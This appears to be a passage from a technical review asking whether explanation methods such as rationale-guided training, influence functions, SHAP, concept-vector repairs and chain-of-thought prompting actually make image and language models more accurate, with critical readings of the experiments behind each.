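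### Changing the pictures or changing the heatmaps

The success of the scrambled copies raises the question of whether a rationale is more useful as a target for the model's explanation or as a tool for editing the training pictures. Earlier work on explanation-guided training had mostly left this open. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared the two uses under the same conditions.

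The researchers pasted small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset onto photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained networks to sort the clothing into ten classes. The outline of each item served as the rationale, so the rationales were exact and needed no manual labelling. The researchers then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. They trained each network on 20,000 pictures and tested it on two sets of 5,000. The shortcut was as reliable in the ordinary test set as in training, but random in the shifted set.

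The four objectives they compared come from VisFIS, a method that Ying, Hase and Bansal published in 2022 for models that answer questions about pictures.

| Objective | What it adds to the prediction loss | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The error in classifying the item alone on a plain background | Training pictures |
| Uncertainty | Any departure from equal probabilities for all classes when a disc covers the item | Training pictures |
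| Invariance | The share of attribution that falls outside the item | Explanation |
| Alignment | The mismatch between the heatmap and the item's outline | Explanation |

Training on foreground-only pictures (sufficiency) raised accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 points on average, while constraining the attributions through invariance or alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points. The constraints improved plausibility more than sufficiency did, increasing the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 points on average.

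Even the accuracy gains may be overstated. The main text says that Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ separately for each objective and setting, taking the value with the highest accuracy on the shifted test, although an appendix says they tuned it on validation data. If someone tries five values of λ and keeps the best on the test set, even a useless penalty will tend to show a small gain over ordinary training, which has no λ to choose. The 1.6-point gain in particular may come from this selection. The same bias applies to sufficiency, but it is less likely to explain a gain three times as large.

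The gains also depended on the shortcut. No objective helped noticeably on pictures without one, and the gains were small where the shortcut was weak. Sufficiency helped most with the coloured square and with backgrounds that nearly always matched the class. Cutting out the item removes both completely. A tint stays on the item after the background has gone, and the gains on tinted pictures were weaker and less regular. The constraints came closer to sufficiency here, though their gains remained small. Uncertainty rarely helped. Many of the improvements on the shifted test came with lower accuracy on the ordinary one, where the shortcut still worked.

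The researchers checked what the networks relied on by showing them the item without the shortcut and the shortcut without the item. After ordinary training with the coloured square, networks did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone, however weakly the square had predicted the class. Sufficiency moved this balance towards the clothing more reliably than the other objectives did. Some of that change is expected, because sufficiency trains a network on the same sort of picture that this check uses, an item on a plain background. The shifted test is better evidence because its pictures have ordinary backgrounds.

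These results come from a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. A vision transformer (a newer type of network) pre-trained on many photographs showed the same pattern, but it was generally more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve.

Ying and colleagues had reported their largest gains on shifted data when they combined all four objectives. In the new experiment, the combination helped with some of the coloured squares, but it did not reliably keep the gains of its best single objective and often reduced accuracy considerably on the ordinary test. Dembinsky and colleagues reused the λ values they had chosen for each objective separately, so tuning them together might give better results.

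They leave open the possibility that constraining attributions can help. They cite Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), who trained networks to find crack tips in materials and derived the target explanation from the physical stress around the tip. Such a target is based on how the data arise. An outline drawn around an object instead shows where a person would look, and the useful evidence may cover only part of that outline or extend beyond it.

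### How a heatmap can improve without the network

Suppose a patch in the corner of every training picture has a brightness s of either 0 or 1, and the network's score for one class is

3s² − 2s³

The score is 0 when the patch is dark and 1 when it is bright, so the patch alone decides the prediction. The gradient of the score is

6s − 6s²

which is zero at s = 0 and at s = 1. A gradient heatmap would therefore show nothing on the patch in any training picture, and a penalty on gradients would find nothing to punish. Covering a bright patch would still change the score from 1 to 0.

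Real networks don't compute this formula, but their millions of parameters allow them to be flat around the training pictures and steep in between. The objective doesn't penalize this. If the patch predicts the label in training, a network that relies on the patch without its explanations showing it has a low prediction loss and a low explanation loss. Its total loss may be lower than that of a network that doesn't use the patch.

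The experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues shows signs of this. They trained networks with gradient heatmaps, then examined them with six explanation methods. Plausibility rose most consistently for the three gradient-based methods. It rose less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. If the networks had simply shifted their reliance to the clothing, the change should have appeared in all six methods.

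Dembinsky and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise it. A heatmap that highlights the right object is normally useful evidence about a network, but it is much weaker evidence if the network was trained to produce such heatmaps.

Ying and colleagues had already argued in VisFIS that more plausible explanations should go with better predictions only if the explanations are also faithful. If a faithful heatmap highlights the object, the network uses the object. Even then, accuracy on new data improves only if the object predicts the label better there than the cue it replaced.

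Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing pixels in order of their attribution and checking how soon the prediction changed. Some ordinary networks scored highly because their heatmaps correctly highlighted the shortcut. When the background matched the class in 95% of training pictures, training for sufficiency made the model more accurate on the shifted test and more reliant on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods.

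The combined objective gave a similar result with the coloured square at 95%. Accuracy on the shifted test rose, the network relied more on the clothing, and the heatmaps moved onto the clothing, but faithfulness fell. The researchers think the heatmaps changed more than the network's reliance on these features did, so they understated how sensitive the network still was to the square.

### Recent methods that report larger gains

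Three methods from 2025 report better results. One of them still uses human rationales and the others generate their own guidance.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues rarely beat ordinary training on their data. They suggest another reason for this, which is that the two losses can pull the same parameters in opposite directions and stall training. Their own method alternates between the losses. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The other keeps most of the network fixed and trains one extra layer so that its internal response to the full picture resembles its response to the marked region alone.

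Tao and Shokri trained 30 networks per setting to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. They then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles. With 50 training pictures, average accuracy was 58.7% after ordinary training, 61.6% with the gradient penalty and 77.2% with their method. With 1,000 pictures, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. Rationales therefore seem most useful where labels are scarce, probably because a mark on the triangle gives a network information it would otherwise need many pictures to learn. When only a tenth of the 1,000 pictures showed foxes, the gain disappeared (83.4%, 82.4% and 82.5%). The main comparison doesn't include a network trained directly on the marked regions, the simple control that did well on X-rays. Tao and Shokri say that developers who already know about a spurious cue would do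 better to remove it from the data.

ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), replaces human rationales with masks produced by a second network, which is trained together with the classifier. The mask network learns to select regions that are enough for the classifier to recognise the object, and without which it can't. Penalties keep the masks small and smooth. The classifier learns to predict the labels and to match its heatmaps to the masks. The method uses no outside knowledge, so any gain has to come from better use of the same data.

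ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training on six of eight collections of photographs and less accurate on the other two, with an average gain of 1.4 points. Those tests used new pictures from the same collections. Hong and colleagues also trained on each of four collections and tested on the other three. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight of these twelve comparisons and less accurate in four. The average gain was a modest 1.3 points, but individual results varied widely, from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 6.6. The tables give no margins of error.

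Hong and colleagues also tried replacing the learned masks with masks from SAM, a general-purpose network that divides pictures into objects. As a deliberately crude alternative, they used each pixel's brightness as its mask value, which trains the classifier to produce heatmaps that highlight whatever is bright.

| Guidance for the heatmaps | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
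| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| Masks from SAM | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Learned masks | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

On VOC2007, brightness did as well as the learned masks. Bright pixels aren't the right reason to call something a dog, so the gain there can't be credited to better explanations. It may come from the extra penalty itself, which can reduce overfitting. On the other three collections, the learned masks did better than brightness, but on LabelMe they did no better than no guidance. Masks from SAM lowered accuracy on all four collections.

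Software can also use attributions to choose which parts of the training pictures to edit. A network may recognise a swan by its head alone and fail when something hides the head. To address this, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use software that finds the regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards another class. It replaces those regions with a mixture of blurred and averaged colour and adds the altered picture to the training data under its original label. The network then has to learn to recognise the swan from its neck or wings as well.

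This use of attributions is almost the opposite of the gradient penalty. The attributions identify the evidence the network depends on most, such as the head, and training then forces it to learn other evidence too, without treating the head as a wrong reason. Because the explanation is never a training target, training doesn't reward the network for producing a misleading one.

The researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object. When they retrained only the final classifier of CLIP, a pre-trained image network, accuracy rose from 71.44% to 77.14% on ImageNet and from 31.63% to 49.67% on ImageNet-R. With ResNet-101, an older network, accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet, from 79.01% to 78.93%, and rose on ImageNet-R from 36.79% to 38.42%.

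In their breakdown of the CLIP result, masking the regions that the attributions selected, without the special filling, gave 72.35% on ImageNet and 34.77% on ImageNet-R. The filling added more than four fifths of the gain on each test. The choice of region does seem to matter. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the attribution methods they tried gave between 89.14% and 91.14% before the filling, compared with 89.50% for ordinary training. But the breakdown doesn't include a comparison that applies the same filling to randomly chosen regions and adds the same number of training pictures. Without that comparison, the 18-point gain on ImageNet-R is evidence for the whole procedure, and it is unknown how much of the gain is due to the attributions.

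## Does repairing the faults that explanations reveal improve predictions?

Developers can also leave the training objective unchanged, explain the finished model, and repair the faults this reveals in the data, the features or the network's internal representations. Some of these repairs improve predictions. The explanation is most useful for locating the fault, because once developers know about a shortcut, they can often remove it by changing the data. However, people often miss a shortcut they haven't been told to look for.

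### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

An influence function explains a prediction by pointing to training examples rather than to parts of the input, as a heatmap does. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted this technique from statistics to modern machine learning. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test case would change if one training example were removed. Removing the example and retraining would give the exact change, but doing this for every example would take far too long.

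Suppose training on n examples gives the parameters θ, and L(z) is the loss on an example z. If the weight of z in training rises by a small amount ε, the parameters move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which a change in the parameters would raise the loss on z fastest. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the data as a whole resist a move in each direction. The influence of z on the loss at a test case t is then

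I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the loss on the test case changes by about −I(z, t)/n. If the influence is positive, removing the example should lower that loss.

The approximation can be close when one wrong label is removed and poor when several are, as a very small model shows. Suppose a model predicts the same number for every case, and training sets this number to the average label. Nine of ten cases have the label 0, and one has the label 10 by mistake, so the model predicts 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the formula estimates that removing the wrong label would lower the prediction by 0.9, to 0.1, which is close to the 0 that retraining would give. If five of the ten cases have the label 10 by mistake, the model predicts 5, and the five separate estimates add up to a drop of only 2.5. Retraining on the other five cases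 would again give 0.

Removing a large group of training points can change a model's parameters so much that the first-order estimate of the effect becomes inaccurate. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposes a second-order formula, which matched the true effect more closely in linear models.

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates for single examples agreed well with actual retraining. In a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They also used influence to attack an image classifier in which they trained only the top layer. For each of 591 test pictures separately, they altered one training picture by an amount too small to see, which reversed the prediction on 335 of the test pictures. The attack shows that influence estimates can be used to find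 changes to the training data that alter predictions.

### Finding wrong labels

Koh and Liang tested whether influence could help repair a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on the words in 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails, then simulated a person who checks emails one by one and corrects any wrong label. The person checked them in order of influence, in order of training loss or at random. The influence ranking used each email's influence on its own loss, I(z, z), so it needed no test data.

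Koh and Liang repeated the experiment 40 times, flipping different labels each time. Checking by influence repaired the data with less work than either alternative. They plot the recovery in test accuracy but don't report it as a number.

Checking the examples with the highest loss is a basic form of error analysis, so it is the comparison that matters here. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang's formula reduces to

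−I(z, z) = (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

where p is the probability the model gives to the email's recorded label and x represents its words. The loss depends on p alone. The second factor is larger for emails with unusual combinations of words, which have more power to move the parameters. Someone who sorts emails by loss is therefore already using the first factor, and influence adds the second. That addition helped in this experiment, but real labelling mistakes are seldom random, and the advantage could be smaller or larger with them.

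High influence doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In a collection of dog and fish pictures, one highly influential example contained both animals. A rare but correctly labelled case can also rank high, so a person should check the top-ranked examples before deleting any.

In another experiment, the labels were correct but the sample was misleading. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, three of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these children, the researchers calculated how much each training example had influenced the model's prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as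 the next most influential patients.

Measuring influence pinpointed the source of the error. But the researchers started from a child whom the model had misclassified, and a table of error rates by age group would also have shown that something was wrong with predictions for children. Either method would have suggested the same natural repair, collecting more children's records. The experiment didn't test a repair, so it doesn't show how much accuracy one would have regained.

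### Choosing training data by estimated influence

If developers can estimate which examples help on a given task, they can build a training set from the most helpful ones. *DsDm* (2024) treats this as an optimisation problem. Given some target tasks, a learning algorithm and a pool of candidate examples, the aim is to choose the subset that gives the best performance on the targets. Nobody can try every subset, so the method uses a datamodel, a simple model that predicts the result of training. In its usual linear form, it is

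loss on the target after training on S ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

Here b is a constant and wᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. The best subset of a given size then consists of the examples with the lowest wᵢ. The sum treats each example separately, so two near-copies can both score well even though the second adds little.

In experiments with language models, this method reliably improved performance on the target tasks. It also improved performance on other tasks when the researchers chose target tasks similar to those they expected the model to be used for.

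*LESS* (2024) applies estimated influence to instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model further on example requests and answers. Training on the 5% of examples with the highest estimated influence beat training on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points on every model and evaluation dataset tested. It often beat training on the full dataset too. Examples selected with one model also worked well for others, so developers can run the selection once and use it for several models.

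Random selection is a weak baseline because it ignores the target task. Any method that uses the target examples has an advantage, since they contain new information about where people will use the model. *LESS* therefore also compares influence with three simpler filters: BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the target; DSIR, which matches word statistics; and RDS, which compares a model's internal representations of the texts. The simpler filters mostly chose examples on the same topic as the target. According to a qualitative analysis, influence was better at finding examples that required the same kind of reasoning.

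This comparison gives some reason to prefer influence to topic matching when the form of the reasoning matters more than the subject. It used Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, and the advantage may not hold for newer models or much larger pools of data. A developer with a good set of target examples should try a similarity filter first because it takes less computation.

### Selecting features by importance

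Murdoch and colleagues cite better feature engineering as one way interpretation can raise accuracy. One automated approach is to score every feature with an explanation method, drop the lowest-scoring ones, and retrain the model.

SHAP is a common source of such scores. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who worked together. To explain one prediction, imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time. The score of feature i is

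φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. To rank features for the whole model, developers ignore the signs and average the scores over many cases.

The true label doesn't appear in this formula, so SHAP measures how much the model relies on a feature, whether or not the feature helps it predict correctly. In a wolf classifier that uses snow, the snow would rank first and the animal's shape might rank near the bottom. Selecting features by importance would keep the snow, which is a shortcut, and might discard the shape, which is better evidence.

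Related features can also lead a developer to discard useful information, because they split importance between them. Suppose a medical model uses temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Temperature is worth 6 points of importance, so each column gets 3, while heart rate gets 4. A developer who keeps only the top feature would choose heart rate. Dropping the lowest-scoring feature and retraining before dropping the next avoids this, because once one temperature column is gone, the other gets all 6 points.

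Averaging also hides features that matter only for rare cases. In the hospital experiment, four of about 20,000 training patients were young children. If an indicator for childhood changed each of their scores by one point and nobody else's, its average importance would be 0.0002. A rule that drops features with low average importance might delete it. That could help here, since the model had learned something false about children, but the same rule would delete an indicator for a rare disease that the model used correctly.

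Developers can select features without an explanation. They can rank features by their correlation with the label, use a penalty that pushes most parameters to zero, or remove a feature, retrain and measure accuracy on validation data. The last method directly measures the effect on accuracy, but with 127 features it takes 127 rounds of training to decide which one to remove first. A SHAP ranking needs only one trained model and suggests where to start, so its advantage is mainly speed. Developers still have to check the result on validation data, and neither method will reject a shortcut that also works on that data.

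Removing features tends to help most when there are few training cases and many useless features, because the model can otherwise fit chance patterns in the data. If the model relies on a shortcut, someone has to know that the feature is misleading, as the crowd workers who edited the newsgroup classifier did.

### Removing a shortcut from inside an image network

Developers can't delete a watermark or a band-aid from images the way they can delete a column from a table. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that finds such a shortcut with heatmaps and then suppresses the network's internal representation of it. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

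Their software computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and groups similar heatmaps. If a network recognises most garbage trucks by their shape but some by a watermark, the heatmaps of the watermarked pictures should form a separate group. The software ranks classes by how clearly their groups separate, and people inspect the pictures in the most distinct groups.

The researchers applied this to a network trained on ImageNet. They found that it used a watermark to recognise garbage trucks, mannequin heads to recognise stoles, and Chinese characters printed across the picture to recognise cartons. They then checked 103 classes by hand and found that a high separation score was a good sign of a shortcut, but some classes with low scores had shortcuts too.

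Distinct groups can also be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained good examples, and the suspicious group, which showed men's upper bodies, ranked third. The search missed faults as well. In one test, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the images of a single digit. When that digit was 8, the network often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its heatmaps did not separate into distinct groups.

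They also tried a simpler method that searched for unusual internal activations without using explanations. It perfectly identified pictures from other classes that the researchers had marked with a grey patch and mislabelled as aeroplanes. When the patch was on genuine aeroplanes, it did no better than chance. Finding a shortcut among correctly labelled pictures seems to need more than a search for outliers. The researchers did not test their heatmap method on the same pictures, so the two methods cannot be compared directly.

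Once people have labelled some pictures that contain the artifact, the software looks for its direction inside the network. Let a be the list of numbers that one layer produces for a picture. A linear classifier learns to separate the lists for pictures with and without the artifact. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the vector v, called a concept activation vector. The repair is

a → a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

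where v·a measures how far the picture extends in the artifact's direction, and z is the average list for pictures without the artifact. If a = (4, 3), v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2), the result is (1, 3). The number linked to the artifact returns to its usual value, and the other stays the same.

Anders and colleagues used this formula in two ways. The projective method inserts it into the finished network, which suppresses the artifact without retraining. The augmentative method instead takes z from pictures with the artifact and adds the artifact's signal to random pictures from all classes while the later layers continue training. The signal then no longer predicts the class, so the network has to learn other cues.

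#### What happened to accuracy

Anders and colleagues say that the projective method will not improve generalisation, because it gives the network no chance to learn a replacement for the shortcut. They applied it to a network that classified faces as male or female with 94.02% accuracy and used shirt collars as a sign of a man. The repair corrected a larger share of the wrong predictions than it spoiled of the right ones, but overall accuracy fell because far more predictions were right to begin with. For example, if a network gets 60 of 1,000 faces wrong, correcting 20% of its errors fixes 12 predictions, while spoiling 2% of its correct predictions breaks about 19.

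The direction for collars also captured visible ears, which men with shirt collars often had, so the repair suppressed both. The drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the repair failed, because collars still predicted the label in the test data.

The augmentative method worked well on the coloured digits. All the networks scored about 99% on a test set with the original mix of colours. When every test digit had the misleading colour, some unrepaired networks fell to about 10%, while the repaired ones stayed close to their original accuracy.

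Results on ImageNet varied with the artifact. As a control, the researchers trained the same network further on unaltered pictures. When they pasted a jigsaw pattern over every validation picture, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network's recovered to about 50%. The garbage-truck watermark stood out in the heatmaps but had little effect on either network, so removing it could hardly improve predictions.

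Pahde and colleagues later compared the two methods on photographs of skin lesions, including some with the stamped text described earlier. In the "altered" test sets below, every picture has the artifact, so it cannot help the network tell the classes apart.

| Network and repair | Stamped text, altered test | Stamped text, original test | Band-aid, altered test | Band-aid, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
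| ResNet-18, none | 35.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-18, projective | 34.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-18, augmentative | 45.3% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 30.2% | 90.8% | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, projective | 29.8% | 90.5% | 80.4% | 85.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0, augmentative | 79.4% | 87.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% |

As Anders and colleagues' warning would suggest, the projective method did not help with the stamped text. The augmentative method helped a lot in one network and modestly in the other. With band-aids, which occur naturally in the data, neither method raised accuracy on the altered test by more than 0.3 points in these two networks, but both raised it by about 1.5 points in a third network, VGG-16.

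Anders and colleagues had reported a much more impressive result for the projective method on skin lesions. When they added the band-aid direction to the network's activations, the average probability it gave to the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the repair reversed nearly all of that drop. But the repair removed the same direction they had just added, so it was almost bound to work. Pasting a band-aid into the picture, as Pahde and colleagues did, is a harder and more useful test. The method has better evidence on coloured digits, where the researchers changed the actual images. Suppressing the colour direction raised accuracy, while suppressing a random direction lowered it considerably.

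Repairing several shortcuts in turn can also bring small gains on altered tests, with little loss of accuracy on the original test. Pahde and colleagues used a gradient penalty to correct VGG-16 for skin markings, then band-aids, then rulers. Accuracy on the altered tests rose from 71.8% to 72.4% for markings, from 71.5% to 74.5% for band-aids and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. On the original test, it fell from 80.1% to 79.9%.

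#### Whether the heatmaps were needed

The heatmaps were useful for finding the shortcut, because someone who had never noticed the Chinese characters on the cartons would have had no reason to test for them. Once the shortcut is known, developers have simpler options, such as pasting the characters onto pictures from other classes and training again. The augmentative method does this when Anders and colleagues apply it directly to the images.

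Another option is to drop the affected pictures. Anders and colleagues object that this discards useful evidence along with the artifact, which is especially a problem when data are scarce. The loss may be small in a large dataset, as it seems to have been when Rieger and colleagues dropped every patched picture from their skin-cancer data.

An explanation can also reduce the work of preparing data. In their 2025 extension of the method, Pahde and colleagues start with a few pictures in which people have identified an artifact and use them to find the direction that represents it in the network. The software scores the supposedly clean pictures along this direction to find more affected ones, updates the direction, and marks where the artifact appears in each picture. Developers can use these labels for any repair they prefer.

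### Do people notice faults they were not told about?

These repairs depend on somebody recognising the fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they don't already know about.

They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background, and it always appeared with one class. To check whether a network used the shortcut, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no shortcut did so more than 10% of the time.

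Then they tested four kinds of heatmap. On hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps of the faulty networks mostly highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap, which showed only the tag, was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps of normal networks, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the simplest gradient heatmap matched the ideal better for normal networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). A developer who saw a bright tag in such a heatmap could easily have tried to fix a network that was not faulty.

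To represent an unknown shortcut, the researchers used pictures that did not contain it and compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks. They concluded that the heatmaps gave no reliable warning of a tag or stripes, but their measurements are less clear. On hand X-rays without the tag, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. The researchers' own scale rates this as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. However, a developer usually has only one network and cannot make this comparison, and a heatmap can differ without looking wrong. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even on pictures that contained it.

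The other explanations had similar limits. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It could detect the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them. Tests of ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, did not reveal the problem. Influence functions could reveal the tag if the user started from a tagged X-ray and noticed that the most influential training images had tags too. The researchers computed influence on a simple model that imitated the network, because influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks.

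#### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend using the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

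| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores did so.

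The explanations still helped somewhat. Unwarned people gave the faulty model a median of 3 when they saw any explanation and 4 when they saw only predictions. They also rated it one point below the normal model when they saw heatmaps or concept scores, but rated both models the same when they saw influential examples. Those examples may have made them more cautious in general without helping them tell the models apart. A rating of 3 indicates mild doubt, which might not make a developer look for the fault.

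In the husky experiment, by contrast, nearly all the students mentioned snow after seeing explanations. Snow is easy to see and name, and the classifier's two mistakes had also pointed to it. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the successes in earlier studies came from cases where people already knew or suspected what the shortcut was.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to their study and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure of how far explanations of faulty and normal models differ, which puts heatmaps, concepts and influential examples on the same scale. Such a difference would show that an explanation contains information about the fault, but not that a person looking at one model could recognise the fault.

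Grouping heatmaps across a whole training set may make faults easier to recognize, because the software brings the affected pictures together and the developer doesn't have to choose the right picture or guess the right concept. But this kind of search did not reveal the bone-age network's reliance on the letter "L". Adebayo and colleagues expect that another automatic method, which divides images into parts and groups the parts, would find a tag but not a blur.

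Testing the model on X-rays from another hospital can expose a fault such as reliance on the tag, even if no one notices it in an explanation. A fall in accuracy would give developers a reason to look for a shortcut, though it would not identify the tag as the cause. The misclassified X-rays would be a sensible place to start.

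## Do explanations make language models more accurate?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Prompts and training data that contain explanations can make such a model more accurate, but attributions seem to contribute little of the gain. Much of it comes from the choice of examples, from reasoning the model writes out before it answers, or from the knowledge of a larger model. Explaining a finished model has most clearly improved accuracy when researchers interpreted its internal features and removed those irrelevant to the task.

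### Explanations before and after the answer

Papers on language models use the word "explanation" for three things:

- attributions that software computes from a trained model;
- reasons in ordinary language, written by a person or a model, for why an answer is correct;
- reasoning that a model writes before it answers, known as chain of thought.

Only attributions are post-hoc explanations in Murdoch and colleagues' sense, because software extracts them from the model. A written reason can be a good argument for an answer without describing how the model reached it. Chain of thought is part of how the model reaches its answer, since each token it writes becomes input for the next. A model that answers better after reasoning has done more computation before answering, so its improvement is not evidence that post-hoc explanation, which comes after the prediction, raises accuracy.

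The order of the explanation and the answer matters in practice. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains solved examples and the model's parameters stay the same. They added an explanation to each example, either before or after its answer, and the model followed the same order on new questions. One task used invented facts about people, another used paragraphs, some of them misleading, and the third (e-SNLI) asked whether one sentence follows from another. Each test had 250 questions.

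| Model and task | No reasons | Reason before answer | Reason after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, invented facts | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| InstructGPT, paragraphs | 53.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002, invented facts | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| text-davinci-002, paragraphs | 77.7% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| text-davinci-002, e-SNLI | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

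A reason written after the answer can't change that answer, so any gain must come from the reasons in the examples. Those reasons clearly helped text-davinci-002 only on the task with invented facts. The model did better on all three tasks when it wrote the reason first, although its e-SNLI result varied a lot with the choice of examples. OPT and GPT-3 gained at most 5.4 points and sometimes lost more than that.

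A reason given after an answer can't affect that answer, but it can still help someone catch a mistake. On the invented facts, the reasons InstructGPT gave after its answers were factually correct when the answers were right, and incorrect when they were wrong, in 89.6% of cases. Ye and Durrett trained a separate program to adjust predictions using automatic estimates of how reliable the reasons were, which improved accuracy on all three tasks. This could work even if the reasons didn't reflect how the model reached its answers, because a false statement in a reason was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

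Chain of thought also helps an observer predict the model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), one model tried to predict another's outputs. Explanations written after the answer improved its predictions only modestly, while chain of thought improved them much more. With one of the predicting models, chain of thought raised the share of exact matches by 17.9 points.

### AMPLIFY

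Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, made the most direct attempt to raise a language model's accuracy with attributions. Computing attributions for a model with 175 billion parameters is expensive, and outsiders often have no access to the parameters. Their method, AMPLIFY, therefore explains a much smaller model and passes the result to the large one:

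1. Developers choose a small proxy model, such as GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters. They usually train it further on the task.
2. They find validation examples that the large model gets wrong. Among these, they keep the ones that the proxy misclassifies most confidently.
3. For each example, software computes how much every word pushes the proxy towards the correct label, and keeps the five words with the highest scores.
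4. A template turns the words into a sentence saying that they are important clues to the correct label. The example, this sentence and the label go into the large model's prompt, followed by the new question.

The confidence score in the second step is

MCS = p(wrong label) − p(true label)

where both probabilities come from the proxy. If the proxy gives a favourable film review a 90% chance of being negative and a 10% chance of being positive, the score is 0.8. The third step might then pick out "great" and "amazing". The attributions in the usual version are gradients multiplied by the numbers that represent each word.

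The researchers tested AMPLIFY on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two models that are now several generations old. They compared it with prompts that gave only examples and answers, and with prompts that also contained step-by-step reasoning written by people. These are the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Answers only | Human reasoning | AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting sarcasm (Snarks) | 75.0% | 69.4% | 91.6% |
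| Judging causes | 57.8% | 63.1% | 76.3% |
| Finding the funny change to a name | 69.6% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Formal fallacies | 51.4% | 54.6% | 59.9% |
| Translation errors | 43.2% | 54.7% | 60.8% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.9% |
| Coin flips | 52.9% | 61.0% | 65.3% |
| Average | 60.8% | 62.9% | 72.7% |

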